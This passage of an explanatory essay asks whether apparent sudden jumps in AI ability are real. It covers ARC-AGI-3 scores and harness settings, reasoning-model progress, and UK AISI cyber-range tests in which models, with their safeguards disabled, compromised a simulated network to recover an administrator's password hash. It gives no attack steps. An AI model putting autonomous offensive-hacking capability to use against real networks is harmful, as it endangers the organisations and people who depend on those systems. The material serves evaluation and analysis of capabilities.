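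As a rough illustration, we can draw one such curve through the first and last models in the table, which gives about 3% for GPT-5.5, 9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 11% for Opus 5. Sol's actual score is close to the curve, but Opus 5 scored nearly three times its predicted score. Uncertainty in the index could explain this gap, because Epoch's 90% range for Opus 5 goes up to 164.7, where the curve gives about 35%. A 12-point rise in a general index is therefore enough, in principle, to take a score from almost nothing to well over half.

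This doesn't prove that ability at these games grew smoothly. The curve is only an analogy, because ARC-AGI-3 scores depend both on how many games a model solves and on how few actions it needs compared with people. The index also averages so many tests that a sudden improvement on one would barely move it.

In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize describes a nearly binary pattern in which leading models play a game about as efficiently as people once they grasp its mechanics. It had expected even models that could solve a game to need far more exploration than people. This pattern would make scores rise steeply once models start to grasp the games. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but doesn't claim that it is a human-level general intelligence.

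### When only the settings change

Some large differences in score involve no change in the model. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record got too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the same model scored 38.3%.

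Astra's results show the same thing. ARC Prize also tested it with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long records. Astra's best score rose from 62.7% on the Standard harness to 99.9% on the Provider Adapter, where it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

Many people compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage did so without mentioning that the harnesses differed. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models use the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing the harness. OpenAI has an obvious interest in arguing for the settings it sells, but on any benchmark, a low score may mean that the test set-up kept a model from using an ability it already had.

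### A jump across many tests

The reasoning models of late 2024, which work through a problem at length before answering, are better evidence of a broad jump in ability. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, had an index of 136.6, compared with 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet three months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that non-reasoning models improve by 6 points a year, so this one release made about a year's progress. The gain may have been smaller, because the 90% range for o1-mini starts at 133.0.

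Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures and comparing how well each curve predicted later results. On three measures (the combined index, a mathematics index and the length of software tasks that models could complete), a separate trend for reasoning models worked best, with a one-off jump followed by progress two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual programming problems that allows only five attempts, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data.

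The three measures on which progress sped up focus heavily on mathematics and programming, which suit training by trial and error. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have sped up as much. The jump also followed a deliberate change in how developers trained and ran their models, so it isn't an example of an ability appearing just because a model got bigger.

### Cyber tests that fell early

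The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates the length of the longest hacking tasks that AI models can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that its researchers estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months, or grew nearly threefold a year. By February 2026 they had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Two new models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

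AISI couldn't tell by how much, because the tests had become too easy. Its set included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a tight limit on how much text it could process. AISI didn't know whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. A version from later in Mythos Preview's development was the first model to complete both of the ranges AISI had at the time, including one that no model had solved before. The earlier version had the same name, so outsiders could not have learned of the change from the name alone.

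AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12.

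The apparently sudden rise from 0% to 100% came on an all-or-nothing test. A model passed if it recovered one administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password) and failed otherwise, so the pass rates alone don't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to passing. For an attack with 30 essential steps, the earlier formula gives a success rate below 1% when each step works 85% of the time, and 74% when each works 99% of the time. The formula is only a rough guide, because real attackers can retry a failed step.

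Other measurements show a more gradual change, at least between the two successful models. Both had a perfect record, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median time of 42.6 hours and a cost of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test also differed from a real attack. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a fault in a router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably benefited from the fault too, but still failed.

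AISI also says the successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. This makes a real change in ability more plausible than the pass rates alone would. However, the earlier ranges were easier and may not have required such methods, so the harder test may partly explain the change in behaviour. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the results are "a floor, not a ceiling".

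### Sudden and unexplained at once

A jump in a score, a jump in the underlying ability and an ability that nobody can explain are three different things. The cases above combine them in different ways:

| Case | Did the score jump? | Did the ability jump? | Can people explain it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 arithmetic | Yes | Apparently not | The jump, yes, as an effect of scoring |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with new settings | Yes | No | The jump, yes |
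| Attention patterns in Pythia | Yes | Yes, during training | Largely |
| Reasoning models in 2024 | Yes | Probably | The training method, but not the full internal mechanism |
| ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 | Yes | Unclear | In part |
| Zero Energy | Yes | Unclear | In part |

"In part" covers quite a lot in the last two cases. On the Standard harness, Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, which people can read. One note gave the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and that the player was carrying nothing. AISI could similarly describe how the models approached the simulated network. But these descriptions of strategy don't explain how the models' weights produce it. On the Provider Adapter, where Astra scored 99.9%, ARC Prize couldn't see the reasoning that the model carried from one move to the next.

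Almost every ability of a large language model is unexplained in the weak sense that nobody has a complete account of what happens inside the model. In that sense, the reasoning models probably combine a sudden improvement with an unexplained mechanism. None of the cases here is the stronger kind, in which an ability was shown to improve suddenly and specialists then studied it closely but could not say how it worked.

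A single proof, such as the Riemann proof of November 2026, doesn't show how fast the ability behind it grew. The proof surprised mathematicians, who couldn't explain it at first, but Claude had already helped with a related result in August, and people began to explain the proof within weeks.

Even if such jumps happen, few will probably be documented. Researchers can train dozens of copies of a small model, and they often confirm that a jump is real by finding the internal mechanism that changed, so the jumps they are surest of are mostly ones they can explain. A frontier model is too expensive to train dozens of times to see whether an ability appears in every run. If one of its abilities appeared suddenly and for no known reason, outsiders would probably see only a surprising benchmark score, and they would have trouble ruling out a harsh scoring rule or a better harness as the cause.
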